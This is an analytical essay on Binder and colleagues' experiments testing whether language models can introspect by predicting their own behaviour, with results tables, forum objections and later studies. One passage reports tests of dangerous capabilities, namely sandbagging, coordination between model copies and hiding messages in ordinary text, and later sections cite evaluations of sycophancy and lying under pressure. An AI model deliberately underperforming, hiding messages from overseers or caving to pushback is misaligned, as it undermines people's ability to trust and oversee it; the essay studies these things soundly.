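# Limits and alternative explanations of Felix Binder's findings on introspection in language models

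## What the experiments tested and what they found

People introspect when they learn about their own thoughts and feelings by attending to them rather than by watching their own behaviour. Philosophers often describe introspection as privileged access, meaning access to facts about oneself that an outside observer lacks, though authors differ on what information and abilities that observer must have. In October 2024, Felix Binder, James Chua, Owain Evans and six co-authors reported that some large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, have a narrow form of introspection.

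In *Looking Inward* (2025), Binder, Chua and colleagues ask whether a language model can know things about itself that it could not have worked out from its training data. They announced their results on 18 October 2024 in a forum post, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, where they limited their claim to simple tasks. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) published the paper the following year.

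Binder and his colleagues studied introspection by testing whether models could predict their own behaviour. Binder explained in the forum discussion that researchers could not read a model's internal states well enough to check a report about them. Anyone can check a model's prediction of its own output, however, by running the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Laine and colleagues had already found that several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, did somewhat well at predicting their own outputs. But a good score alone proves little, because a model might do well by guessing what any sensible model would say.

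The central idea of the experiment is to use a second model as an outside observer. The researchers train two different models, M1 and M2, on examples of M1's behaviour, then have each predict what M1 does on new material. They call M1's predictions self-prediction and M2's cross-prediction. The main measure is the self-prediction advantage, the amount by which M1's predictions are more accurate than M2's. On their conference poster, Binder and colleagues compare the models to two people, Bob and Alice. Bob can observe Alice's behaviour for as long as he likes, but only Alice knows that she is thinking about polar bears.

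The training here is finetuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Each example pairs an input with a desired output, and the process adjusts the model's internal weights to make outputs of that kind more likely. A forward pass is one run of the network from its input to the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A long answer takes many forward passes, each starting from the text so far, but the model produces no intermediate text within a single pass.

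### One question, worked through

In one prompt from the training material, the model has to name the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". The list has no correct continuation, so different models give different answers. A model's object-level behaviour is what it outputs when given the prompt directly, which in the paper's example is "Togo".

In a separate conversation, where the model could not see its first answer, the researchers asked what the second character of its response would be if someone asked it for the next country after Laos, Peru, Fiji. The correct answer is "o", because this model had answered "Togo". A model that would have answered "Chad" should reply "h". The feature that the question asks about, here the second character, is the behaviour property. Other properties in the study include the first word of the output, whether it starts with a vowel, whether a number is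 even, and whether the model's choice between two options is the more wealth-seeking one.

Why go through a property at all? If the question were simply "what would you answer?", a model could ignore the hypothetical wrapping and respond to the prompt inside it. Binder reported that models do much better at this plain repetition, and that GPT-3.5 in particular can reproduce its own answer fairly well while struggling to extract a property of it. Asking for the second character adds a step that repetition does not cover. (Whether that step involves anything introspective is a separate matter, and forum readers disputed it from the start.)

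The researchers also barred the models from reasoning in writing before they answered (chain of thought). With it, a model could write out "Togo" and then read the second letter off its own text. Without it, the model has to determine both the country and the letter internally. Binder also argued that, by default, a model's inner state at one token carries over to the next only through the text already written, so the state would be gone by the time the model tried to introspect on it. This is too strong, since the attention mechanism lets later positions draw on values computed at earlier ones. But the ban doesn't depend on this argument, because a written intermediate answer would make the test close to trivial either way.

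### The training and the scoring

Binder and colleagues used twelve datasets, six for training and six held out for testing. The training set has completions of Wikipedia sentences, sequences of countries and of colours, science questions from the multiple-choice test ARC, and two sets of scenarios about seeking wealth or power. The held-out set is deliberately similar, with sentences from stories, sequences of animals and of English words, multiple-choice questions from the broad knowledge test MMLU, and scenarios about short-term gain and self-preservation. The behaviour properties are the same in both sets. A model might train on the second character of Wikipedia completions and be tested on the second character of animal names, so the held-out results show transfer to new material but not to new kinds of question.

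Each model trained on about 30,000 examples, in a single pass to limit memorisation. M1 and M2 received the same number and mix of examples, but one difference slightly favours M2. Finetuning a model on its own behaviour changes that behaviour a little. Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, trained on the answers it gave before finetuning but was tested against the answers it gave afterwards. GPT-4o, as M2, trained on answers Llama gave after finetuning, so its training and test answers came from the same version of Llama.

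To score a prediction, the researchers ran M1 on the prompt at temperature 0, where a model is supposed to pick its most probable output every time. In practice, OpenAI's models are not fully consistent at this setting. Binder said the team sampled repeatedly to allow for this, but that the inconsistency still limits how accurately anything can predict the models' outputs.

If a model produces even numbers 80% of the time, always guessing "even" scores 80% with no insight into any particular prompt. Binder and his coauthors call the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer the mode baseline. They compute it separately for each model, task and property, and count anything that does not beat it as a failure. The headline accuracies average over yes-or-no questions and questions with dozens of possible answers, so a score near 50% does not mean the model is guessing at random.

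### Who predicts whom

On the held-out datasets, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama 70B's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for Llama 70B's predictions of GPT-4o. The self-prediction advantage was therefore about 17 points for Llama 70B and 13 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 also predicted itself better than other models predicted it, though the authors could afford to test it against only some of the others.

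GPT-3.5 is the exception. Its advantage was 0.8 points, which is statistically significant (p = 0.002) but too small to rely on. It had no advantage on new prompts from the six training datasets, while the other three models kept theirs. Binder and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5 being weak at self-prediction in general, with trouble on several properties, including the second character, so that a more capable model can predict its behavior better than it can.

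### The gain from training, and the refusals

The models did not show clear evidence of introspection without finetuning. Finetuning raised self-prediction accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 70B, and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5.

Some of these gains may come from models learning about themselves. But untrained models refuse about half of the hypothetical questions, typically by replying that a language model cannot predict what it would have said, or they break the format by giving a whole word instead of one character. The authors count every such reply as a wrong prediction, to stop a model from scoring well by declining the hard questions. This could lower the starting figures a lot. A model that refused half the questions and got 60% of the rest right would score 30%, and finetuning could raise that score substantially just by teaching it to answer.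 So the rise from 32.6% to 49.4% combines learning to answer in the required format with learning to predict more accurately, in unknown proportions.

The comparison between M1 and M2 avoids this problem. After finetuning, both models answer nearly all the questions, and M2 has had as much practice as M1 at replying with a single letter. When a forum critic objected that finetuning can raise a score without improving the underlying ability, Binder granted that getting models to follow the format was a big confounder, but he added that the gap between the two trained models "remains to be explained".

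The same critic also objected that a model with real access to itself should not need training to use it. Binder replied that the training elicits an ability the model already has but has had no occasion to use, since predicting oneself is an odd task that models probably never meet in ordinary training. As evidence, he cited the finding that more data stops helping fairly early. That finding is consistent with his explanation, but it is equally consistent with the models having learned a new skill quickly and having nothing further to learn.

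### Controls on the comparison

M1 may already have known more about itself before finetuning, for instance because its original training data included descriptions of its behaviour. Binder and colleagues answer that self-prediction was weak before finetuning, when only GPT-4o beat the mode baseline, and only slightly. This is their least convincing control, because the refusals lowered those scores, which makes them poor evidence that the knowledge was absent. Binder and colleagues also checked whether models' predictions before finetuning fit their own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour. For most models there was no notable difference, but the predictions of Llama 70B and GPT-4o, the two models in the main comparison, fit their own behaviour somewhat better.

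Testing in both directions gives stronger evidence, because a difference in general ability can't explain why each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. If Llama 70B had won on its own behaviour only because it learned this type of task better, or because its finetuning settings happened to suit it, it should also have predicted GPT-4o's behaviour better than GPT-4o did, but it did worse by 13 points.

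Then there is the possibility that M2 needed more examples, since it was learning about a stranger. The authors varied the number of examples GPT-4o received about Llama 70B:

| Training examples | GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama 70B |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.8% |
| 5,000 | 34.7% |
| 10,000 | 35.2% |
| 20,000 | 34.5% |
| 30,000 | 35.1% |

GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stops improving after about 5,000 training examples, well short of the 48.5% that Llama reaches when predicting itself. When predicting GPT-4, GPT-4o levels off at 36.2%, compared with 49.6% for GPT-4 predicting itself. Another 30,000 examples of the same sort seem unlikely to close the gap, but its size is less certain. GPT-4o predicts Llama with 31.8% accuracy in the main results and 35.1% here, with the same amount of data. Using the higher figure reduces Llama's advantage from about 17 points to about 13.

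The last control has a short history. The hypothetical questions address the model as "you", and in the original experiments they did so for M2 too, although the correct answers described a different model. The forum critic pointed out that this might handicap M2, which was in effect learning to give false answers about itself. Binder agreed that it was possible. The team had assumed the effect would wash out over enough examples, he wrote, "but we haven't tested it". (A footnote in the October 2024 version by Binder and colleagues had been a little more confident, citing early experiments that suggested no harm.)

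By the ICLR version, Binder and his coauthors had tested whether the wording of the prompts explained the gap, by retraining GPT-4o to predict GPT-4 with prompts that referred to "another model" instead of "you". Its accuracy rose from 34.9% to 35.7%, compared with 48.6% for GPT-4 predicting itself. For this pair, then, the wording accounts for less than one percentage point of a gap of nearly 14. They report the test only for this pair, two models from the same company, and not for the pairing with Llama. They also left out the reverse experiment that the critic had proposed, in which M1 learns to predict a "model X" that is actually M1. That would show whether M1's advantage depends on the question being about "you".

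Later researchers have mostly accepted that the gap exists and argued about its cause. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) agree that a model predicts its own behaviour better than an equally informed outsider does. But they stress that the ability comes from finetuning and is compatible with self-simulation, in which the model internally computes the answer it would give and reads the property off that answer. In their view, this would amount to privileged access without second-order computation, which is processing that represents the system's own states rather than merely using them. Song and colleagues offer a more deflationary explanation, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* summarises. They suggest that models are better at predicting other models that resemble them, and that no model resembles M1 as closely as M1 itself does.

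## Where self-prediction fails and how well it is calibrated

Self-prediction training generalized to new datasets when the questions were similar to those in training. Binder and colleagues had much less success when they asked about a property that depends on more of the model's answer or tested a different sort of self-knowledge.

### Further into the answer

Even among the properties in the study, accuracy falls quickly as the question moves further into the output. After training, the four models scored as follows:

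| Model | First word | Second word | Third word | First character | Second character | Third character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.6% | 15.1% | 8.6% | 58.4% | 49.3% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4 | 41.6% | 13.5% | 8.0% | 62.1% | 57.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 70B | 67.3% | 12.2% | 6.1% | 63.7% | 47.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 11.3% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 32.4% | 23.6% |

Self-prediction accuracy declines gradually for later characters, but for words it drops sharply after the first. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the third word by just over one percentage point, and the trained model still did not beat the mode baseline on that word.

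A plausible reason is that a network normally produces the next token at the end of a prompt, so the first word and its letters are readily available. To predict the second word, the model has to determine the first and then what would follow it, without writing anything down. Some of the drop may also come from the test material, because one-word animal names have no third word and the later positions must rely more on story sentences, where the wording is less constrained.

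In earlier experiments, Binder and colleagues tested properties that depend on far more of the answer. They asked models to name the main character of a 500-word detective story they would write, to say whether a paragraph on photosynthesis would exceed 20 words, and to say whether a film review would be positive or negative. They also asked whether a user's hint had swayed a model's answer, whether the model would back down if the user said "Are you sure?", and whether its answer to a test question would be correct. Most models could not beat the mode baseline on these properties. The team left them out of the main comparison, reasoning that they could not test for a self-prediction advantage where a model cannot predict itself at all. This is sensible, but it means the headline accuracies cover properties selected partly because models could predict them.

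Binder and colleagues suggest that the harder properties require a model to simulate too many tokens in a single forward pass. This explanation fits the detective story well but fits the questions about hints and correctness poorly, because the answer to a multiple-choice question is one letter. To know whether a hint swayed it, a model has to compare the answer it gave with the one it would have given without the hint, which takes several steps of reasoning. Their other suggestion, that models struggle to chain such steps internally, explains these cases better.

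Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on the authors' forum post, argued that long outputs should not be an obstacle. Someone who hates violent films can predict from that taste alone that they would review a slasher film negatively, without imagining watching it. Ruthenis thought that a model able to reflect on itself should have such high-level self-knowledge, and that a model detailed enough to simulate its own outputs should be able to consult these facts even more easily. If so, review sentiment should be one of the easy properties to predict, and failure on it counts against introspection.

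A co-author agreed that longer responses would make a good test, but distinguished noticing a current state, such as a headache coming on, from knowing a pattern in one's own behaviour, such as being shy among new people. People call both introspection, but the second may involve no privileged access, since another model with the same observations could learn the same pattern. Ruthenis replied that "I hated this movie" is also a fact about a current state, and that the wording of the review comes from that state.

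Ruthenis is right that length alone need not make sentiment hard to predict. But simulation doesn't imply self-knowledge, because a network can arrive at its own next word by running as usual, without storing any description of its tastes. The review question was also a weak test of taste. The example prompt is about *The Appearing Sensations*, described as a 2022 drama from Peru, and the answer must be either strong approval or strong disapproval. A model with firm and well-understood preferences would have little to apply them to, so a slasher film would have been a better choice.

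### Other kinds of self-knowledge

Binder and colleagues next tested whether training a model on self-prediction improved its self-knowledge in general. To control for practice with the format, they trained a second copy of GPT-4o on similar tasks but put worked examples in each prompt, which let it learn the tasks without introspecting.

On the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, the self-prediction model scored 0.48 overall, the comparison model 0.49, and ordinary GPT-4o 0.47. The self-prediction model did clearly better only on the Predict Tokens part, where it scored 0.41 and the other two each scored 0.26. Binder and his coauthors point out that this task is very similar to the model's training.

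They also retested three of the properties that models had earlier failed to predict: the effect of a hint, the effect of "Are you sure?", and whether an answer would be correct. All three versions of GPT-4o scored between 47% and 55%, about chance for yes-or-no questions.

Other tests measured abilities that could be dangerous. In a coordination game, copies of a model try to settle on the same answer without communicating, which should be easier for a model that can predict itself. Training raised GPT-4o's score from -0.05 to 0, which the authors still consider low. They found no improvement in sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Hiding messages inside ordinary text improved by one percentage point, which they attribute to variation between training runs. These results are mildly reassuring about safety, but they also show that the trained skill was narrow.

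A model that fails to predict whether its answers are correct may still have relevant information that a direct question does not bring out. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports by having models play games. In one, a model either answers a hard question or passes it to a teammate, so playing well depends on recognizing when it is likely to be wrong. The models' decisions correlated only weakly with their own uncertainty, at most about 0.3 to 0.5 after controlling for how hard the questions looked.

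Ackerman's second game is a form of self-prediction. The researcher tells a model that its previous answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. The model can reliably avoid repeating itself only if it can work out what it would have said. Several models changed their answers more often than in a control condition. But only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini did so on both sets of questions in a way that Ackerman could not attribute to another strategy, such as choosing at random or picking an implausible option.

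### Calibration

Self-predictions can be judged on calibration as well as accuracy. A model is well calibrated about itself if the probabilities of its predictions match those of its behaviour. At temperature 1, a model picks outputs in proportion to the probabilities it gives them, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In Binder and colleagues' example, a model asked for an animal replies "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character of its reply is therefore "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. A perfectly calibrated model, asked to predict that character, would answer "a" and "e" at the same rates.

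To measure calibration, the team took 1,000 prompts that the models had not trained on and sampled 20 direct answers and 20 predictions for each. They sorted the possible behaviours into bins by how often each one actually occurred, and compared the average actual probability in each bin with the average predicted probability. The mean absolute deviation (MAD) is the average of these gaps in percentage points, and a lower MAD means better calibration.

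Averaging within bins can hide prediction errors. If the real probability of "a" is 60% on each of two prompts, and a model predicts 90% for one and 30% for the other, the errors cancel and the bin looks perfectly calibrated.

| Property | GPT-4o: self-trained | GPT-4o: cross-trained | GPT-4o: untrained | Llama 70B: self-trained | Llama 70B: cross-trained | Llama 70B: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
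| First word | 6.2 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 3.1 | 24.0 | 23.4 |
| Second character | 12.5 | 20.9 | 18.3 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 23.0 |
| Ethical stance | 6.9 | 42.4 | 45.6 | 25.3 | 19.5 | 24.8 |
| Among options | 11.9 | 18.0 | 26.4 | 12.9 | 17.0 | 14.0 |

For predictions of a response's second character, self-prediction training lowered Llama 70B's MAD from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-prediction training lowered it only to 21.3. The improvement from self-prediction training is surprising because the training answers were sampled at temperature 0, so they carried no information about how often the model would have given a different answer.

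The pattern does not hold for ethical stance, which covers questions such as whether the model's choice favours short-term gain. Llama's self-trained MAD on this property is 25.3, worse than the cross-trained 19.5 and slightly worse than with no training. Training did raise its accuracy on the property from 60.4% to 72.7%, so Llama became better at naming its likely choice but not at judging how likely that choice was. On the "among options" property, which asks whether the model's answer belongs to a given set, Llama gained only about a point over the untrained model.

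A forum critic objected that calibration curves can slope the right way without showing good calibration. Binder agreed that the calibration was imperfect, but thought it notable that models also did well on their second and third most likely behaviours, which never appeared as answers in training. On the second-character task, GPT-4o's MAD is 22.1 for its most likely behaviour, 4.5 for the second and 3.8 for the third. Llama's figures are 12.3, 3.5 and 3.4.

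The small errors on second and third choices are weaker evidence of good calibration than they seem. A second choice cannot have a probability above 50%, nor a third choice one above 33%, and most will be well below these limits. A model that predicted 5% for every such choice would rarely be far off. GPT-4o does make a large error on the top answer, where the probability can be much higher.

### Matching a distribution without knowing it

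The commenter Archimedes raised a more basic problem with the calibration results. If a black box returns whole numbers, anyone can estimate how often the last digit is 7 by running the box many times, without understanding how it works. Similarly, if training merely taught a model to answer the original prompt and take the second letter, 20 samples would give roughly the right distribution of letters even if the model had no grasp of that distribution. Archimedes proposed asking a model directly for its three most likely answers and their probabilities.

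The authors liked the idea but doubted that it would add much to their existing evidence. They also cited research in which models state their confidence in an answer as a percentage, and expected that training could extend this to several possible answers.

Archimedes's analogy overlooks when the random draw happens. The black box produces a number before the observer takes its last digit, but a language model answering the hypothetical question draws nothing at random until it outputs the letter. Everything before that is a fixed calculation. If that calculation settled on "cat" and read off the second letter, the model would say "a" every time. To say "a" 70% of the time, it has to represent several animals at once and combine those that share a second letter. This supports the authors' view that the prediction draws on a range of possible answers and not just the most likely one.

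As Archimedes pointed out, the calibration result does not show that a model could report the odds if asked. The best scores in the table, those for first words, are also the least informative, because there is almost nothing to combine and a model that gives its usual answer with its usual probabilities will automatically get a low MAD.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the test that Archimedes wanted. The researchers chose 196 two-option ethical dilemmas because three AI judges disagreed about them. A model had to predict, without writing out any reasoning, what probabilities it would give the two options after reasoning step by step. The researchers compared this prediction with the average of ten answers the model gave after reasoning. They also recorded its immediate answer as a baseline.

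Forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of its own considered verdicts were much closer to those verdicts than its gut answers were. This is progress on the earlier limits, since the verdict comes at the end of a long output. But a prompt that mentions careful reasoning may just produce more moderate numbers. Those could score better without any self-knowledge, because KL divergence, the standard measure used to compare the two probability distributions, heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A second model's forecasts of GPT-5.2's verdicts would help separate self-knowledge from caution.

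### How far later work moves the limits

Naphade and colleagues also asked untrained models to predict a given word of their answer to a creative-writing prompt. The models were right between 38% and 60% of the time, well above the second- and third-word scores reported earlier. The difference probably comes largely from the prompts, not from better self-prediction. Both studies tested GPT-4o, which scored 55.8% here without training, while its finetuned version averaged about 28% over the first three words in the earlier results. The paper also gives the word's position as first to tenth in one place and first to third in another, and it does not break the scores down by position.

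Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied what drives a model's choices rather than what it will say. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each making a different kind of purchase. "Macbeth", for example, is shopping for a condo and considers five attributes, such as ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between -100 and 100 for each attribute. They finetuned GPT-4o on 50 choices per character that followed these weights, but never showed it the weights.

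Plunkett and colleagues then used a new set of choices to estimate the weights the model had learned, and asked it in separate conversations to state them. The stated weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Common sense cannot explain this, because the weights were random, and GPT-4o without the finetuning reached only 0.10. After further training on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74. The best figure they cite for people in comparable studies is about 0.80.

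The extra training also helped with preferences that nobody had trained into the model. When GPT-4o made choices for 100 new characters, such as picking a cereal for Jean Valjean, the correlation between its reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71. Binder and colleagues had looked for this broader transfer and mostly not found it, though here it stays within one kind of task. The experiment also didn't compare GPT-4o's reports with another model's predictions. Another model might guess quite well which cereal GPT-4o would pick for Jean Valjean, and this experiment lacked the random weights that ruled out such guesses in the first one.

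Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect. Finetuning the models on the choices may also have trained them to give the matching reports without introspecting when asked. Singh and colleagues raise the same possibility, that the reports come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens.

The most demanding test so far, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), includes a control question that doesn't refer to the model itself. The paper measures models on nine evaluations of behaviours including demographic bias, lying under pressure and sycophancy. The sycophancy evaluation, which resembles the "Are you sure?" question, records how often a model abandons a correct answer under pushback in each of many academic subjects. The model has to predict those rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject.

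Across all nine evaluations, models' descriptions of themselves had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. When Blandfort and Pawar asked the same thing about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted each model's behaviour about equally well, at 0.28. Larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no detectable improvement in their self-reports, although a small one can't be ruled out. This is close to a direct test of the high-level self-model that Ruthenis had in mind, and the models seem to have a general model of AI assistants instead.

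Blandfort and Pawar repeated the self-prediction training of Binder and colleagues on four newer open models, with 30,000 examples. Accuracy on held-out behaviours rose from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 34.2% to 70.2% for a Qwen model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash already scored 62.2% before training, far above its mode baseline of 38.4%, so some recent models need much less training on the basic task than GPT-4o did. But the training barely improved broader self-knowledge. The correlation between Llama's self-descriptions and its behaviour went from 0.18 to 0.19.

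They suggest a reason, which they label as interpretation. The network has to compute its next response to a prompt anyway, so training only needs to connect the prediction to that computation. A general tendency, such as how often the model gives in to pushback, is spread across many situations and may not be present in any single forward pass. If that is right, longer training of the same kind won't help. Blandfort and Pawar propose testing this by training a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to predict its own rates of behaviour. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present and the model fails to report it.

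## What could produce the self-prediction advantage

Blandfort and Pawar suggested that self-prediction training only has to connect the prediction to a computation that the network performs anyway. Two commenters on a forum post by Binder and his coauthors had made a similar point in 2024. They further argued that if this is all the training does, M1 could predict its own behavior better than M2 can without any self-knowledge.

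### The rephrasing objection

Archimedes thought it obvious that a model would predict its own outputs better than another model would, since it uses much the same processing to answer a question directly and to answer a hypothetical question about what it would say. Suppose someone splits a dataset in half at random and fits a linear regression and a logistic regression to each half. The two linear regressions may well agree with each other more than with either logistic regression, but this wouldn't make linear regression introspective.

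Thane Ruthenis developed the idea into an account of what finetuning does. In this account, a model before finetuning interprets "if you were asked" literally, and its reasoning about the hypothetical conversation becomes muddled. Finetuning pushes it towards the right letter, and the easiest way to produce that letter is to ignore the framing. "If you were asked for the next country after Laos, Peru, Fiji, what would be the second character of your response?" becomes "What is the second character of the next country after Laos, Peru, Fiji?", and the model picks a country and takes its second letter.

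The list of countries has no correct continuation, so M1 chooses the country it tends to choose and then gives the requested letter, which usually matches the one in its direct answer. M2 goes through the same two steps but often chooses a different country. M1 therefore predicts its own answers better because it responds consistently to two wordings of one question. Ruthenis compared this to naming the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton", which takes two steps of reasoning but no introspection.

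The authors first replied that untrained models do badly at hypothetical questions, which would be odd if these were only rewordings of the direct questions. But Ruthenis's account explains this, because an untrained model has not yet learned to drop the framing. The authors also pointed out that the direct answer ("Honduras", in their example) is very different from a single letter, so the model has to compute a property of that answer. Ruthenis accepted the extra step but said it had nothing to do with the hypothetical framing. A co-author then agreed that the words "if you were asked" don't matter. This concession is important because without the framing, the question is about countries and not about the model.

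The co-author's remaining argument was that M2 could not work out M1's answers even after training on thousands of them, whereas any capable model could work out who the president's mother was, because the training data imply it. This shows that M1 has something M2 lacks, but that could be just a tendency to say "Togo", and M1 can act on a tendency without knowing that it has one.

The comparison with M2 counts against a simpler explanation, that M1 predicts itself better only because its behaviour follows an easy rule, such as repeating the last item in a list. Binder and colleagues point out that a more capable M2 would learn such a rule too, and M1's advantage would disappear.

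### Self-simulation

Binder and his coauthors speculate that the advantage comes from a mechanism they call self-simulation. A network processes its input in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. In their example, the model has to give the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount". Partway through the layers, it would compute "Fuji", the word it would have said, and some layers later it would extract the "u".

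These are the same two steps as in Ruthenis's account. The accounts differ only in what the model represents after the first step. It represents "Fuji" as what it would say if it is simulating itself, and just as the answer if it has dropped the framing.

The reported results don't distinguish between the two accounts. Both explain why M1 predicts its own behavior better than M2 does, and why accuracy is lower for later parts of the output. Both also fit the calibration results, since a model can give weight to several countries at once without representing them as things it might say. Archimedes suggested comparing a finetuned model's internal activity on the direct and hypothetical questions. This might show that the model computes "Fuji" as a step toward "u", but that would follow from both accounts.

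A more useful test would need prompts where the model's output differs from its answer to the question inside them. For example, if a model would refuse a request with "I'm sorry", the second character of its response is an apostrophe, but a model that had merely dropped the framing would have no reason to give that answer. Binder and his coauthors excluded prompts that the model refused to answer directly, which simplified scoring but removed such cases.

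The advantage also disappears on some questions. In the October 2024 version of their paper, Binder and colleagues trained Llama 70B to predict whether it would change an answer when the user said "Are you sure?". It reached 74.5%, against a baseline of 50%, but GPT-4o reached 76.5% after training on Llama's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both learned to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different, but neither judged claims about its own behaviour better than the other model did. However, the same paper notes that Li and colleagues found an advantage in predicting the effect of hints.

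Both accounts can explain these failures. If predicting whether M1 would back down takes too many steps for one forward pass, M1 has to rely on general patterns in the training examples, which M2 can learn equally well.

### What the cross-trained models predict

One chart in the ICLR paper gives a clue about what M2 is doing. Binder and colleagues compared every model's predictions with every model's actual behaviour, so it is possible to check how well M2's predictions about M1 match M2's own direct answers. The scores below are the proportion of predictions that match:

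| Model making the predictions | Trained to predict | Match with its own behaviour | Match with its target's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 70B | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama 70B | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
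| GPT-3.5 | Llama 70B | 0.38 | 0.30 |

All nine cross-trained models match their own behaviour better than their target's, by 8 to 15 points. Some match their own behaviour as well as a self-trained model does. GPT-4, for example, scores 0.53 on its own behaviour after training on GPT-4o's answers and 0.52 after training on its own.

Binder and his coauthors do not comment on this pattern, but it suggests that M2 has learned to do what Ruthenis described. M2 seems to answer the question itself and report the relevant property of its own answer, rather than predict M1, even though it was trained on M1's answers. This would explain why extra training examples eventually stopped helping M2, and why rewording the questions to be about "another model" made almost no difference.

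If so, M2 is a weak test of what an observer could learn from M1's answers. The argument for privileged access assumes that M2 learns everything it can from those answers, so that no observer could learn from them what M2 misses. A predictor that actually modelled M1's habits might do better. But the pattern also supports the authors' case. Models learned to match their own behaviour without training on any of their own answers, so M1's success is unlikely to come from facts about M1 in the finetuning data.

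Some of these gaps may arise because some behaviours are easier to predict. Other models' scores offer a rough check. Llama 70B, trained to predict itself, matches GPT-4o and the GPT-4 trained to predict GPT-4o equally well, at 0.27, so a difference in predictability probably doesn't explain that GPT-4's 11-point gap. The cause of the 10-point gap for the GPT-4o trained to predict Llama is less clear. GPT-4, trained to predict itself, also matches that GPT-4o better than it matches Llama (0.33 against 0.26), so much of the gap could come from OpenAI's models behaving alike.

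### Changing the model's behaviour

In another experiment, Binder and his coauthors changed a model's behaviour and checked whether its self-predictions changed too. They started with a GPT-4o model already trained to predict itself and finetuned it on 1,000 direct answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to shift its behaviour while keeping its answers sensible. None of the new examples contained a hypothetical question. The team kept the number small because models trained on more examples lost the ability to predict themselves.

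They then asked hypothetical questions about new prompts on which GPT-4o's direct answer had changed. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The averages for GPT-4 were 33.6% and 12.2%, and for Llama 70B 30.4% and 19.5%, but the results varied by property:

| Property | GPT-4o: new | GPT-4o: old | GPT-4: new | GPT-4: old | Llama 70B: new | Llama 70B: old |
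|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 43.6% | 22.5% | 47.2% | 7.2% | 47.7% | 12.6% |
| Second character | 33.8% | 23.7% | 45.5% | 19.6% | 21.4% | 17.8% |
| Third character | 24.9% | 18.3% | 30.9% | 15.6% | 13.7% | 16.8% |
| Ethical stance | 76.0% | 24.0% | 92.4% | 7.6% | 61.3% | 38.7% |
| Among options | 66.4% | 33.6% | 78.0% | 22.0% | 30.4% | 69.6% |

The last two properties have only two possible answers, and the test covers only prompts where the answer changed. A prediction that misses the new behaviour must therefore match the old one, so the percentages for the two behaviours add up to 100%. On "among options", Llama predicted its new behaviour 30.4% of the time and its old behaviour the other 69.6%.

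The published figures for GPT-3.5 appear to be a mistake. They are identical to its scores before and after self-prediction training, which come from a different experiment. Its two scores for "among options" are 71.1% and 86.6%, which add up to more than 100%. In the text of their 2024 version, Binder and colleagues describe GPT-3.5's results only as weak.

The extra finetuning might have made GPT-4o more predictable instead of preserving its ability to predict itself. To check, Binder's team resampled the test prompts so that the old and new answers were about equally varied (had similar entropy). GPT-4o's predictions still matched its new behaviour more often (36.3%) than its old behaviour (21.3%).

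This is good evidence against memorised self-descriptions. If GPT-4o had relied on facts about itself learned during self-prediction training, it should have kept predicting its old behaviour, because nothing in the new data described the change. Memorisation may play some part in Llama's result on "among options", which matches what memorisation would produce.

But the experiment doesn't count against rephrasing. Suppose a model used to answer "Somalia" and now answers "China". If it handles the hypothetical question by picking a country and taking the second letter, its reply will change from "o" to "h" without the model having to detect any change in itself. Self-simulation would produce the same change, so the experiment can't separate the two accounts either.

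### Similarity between models

Another objection is that M1 and M2 may be too different for a fair comparison. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that M1 would predict its own behavior better than M2 does even without special access, because no model is more like M1 than M1 itself. Evidence of introspection would require a "same model effect", an advantage larger than similarity alone predicts.

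This fits well with the rephrasing objection. If M2 answers the question itself and reports the property of its own answer, it will be right about M1 whenever the two models would have given the same answer, which happens more often when the models are similar.

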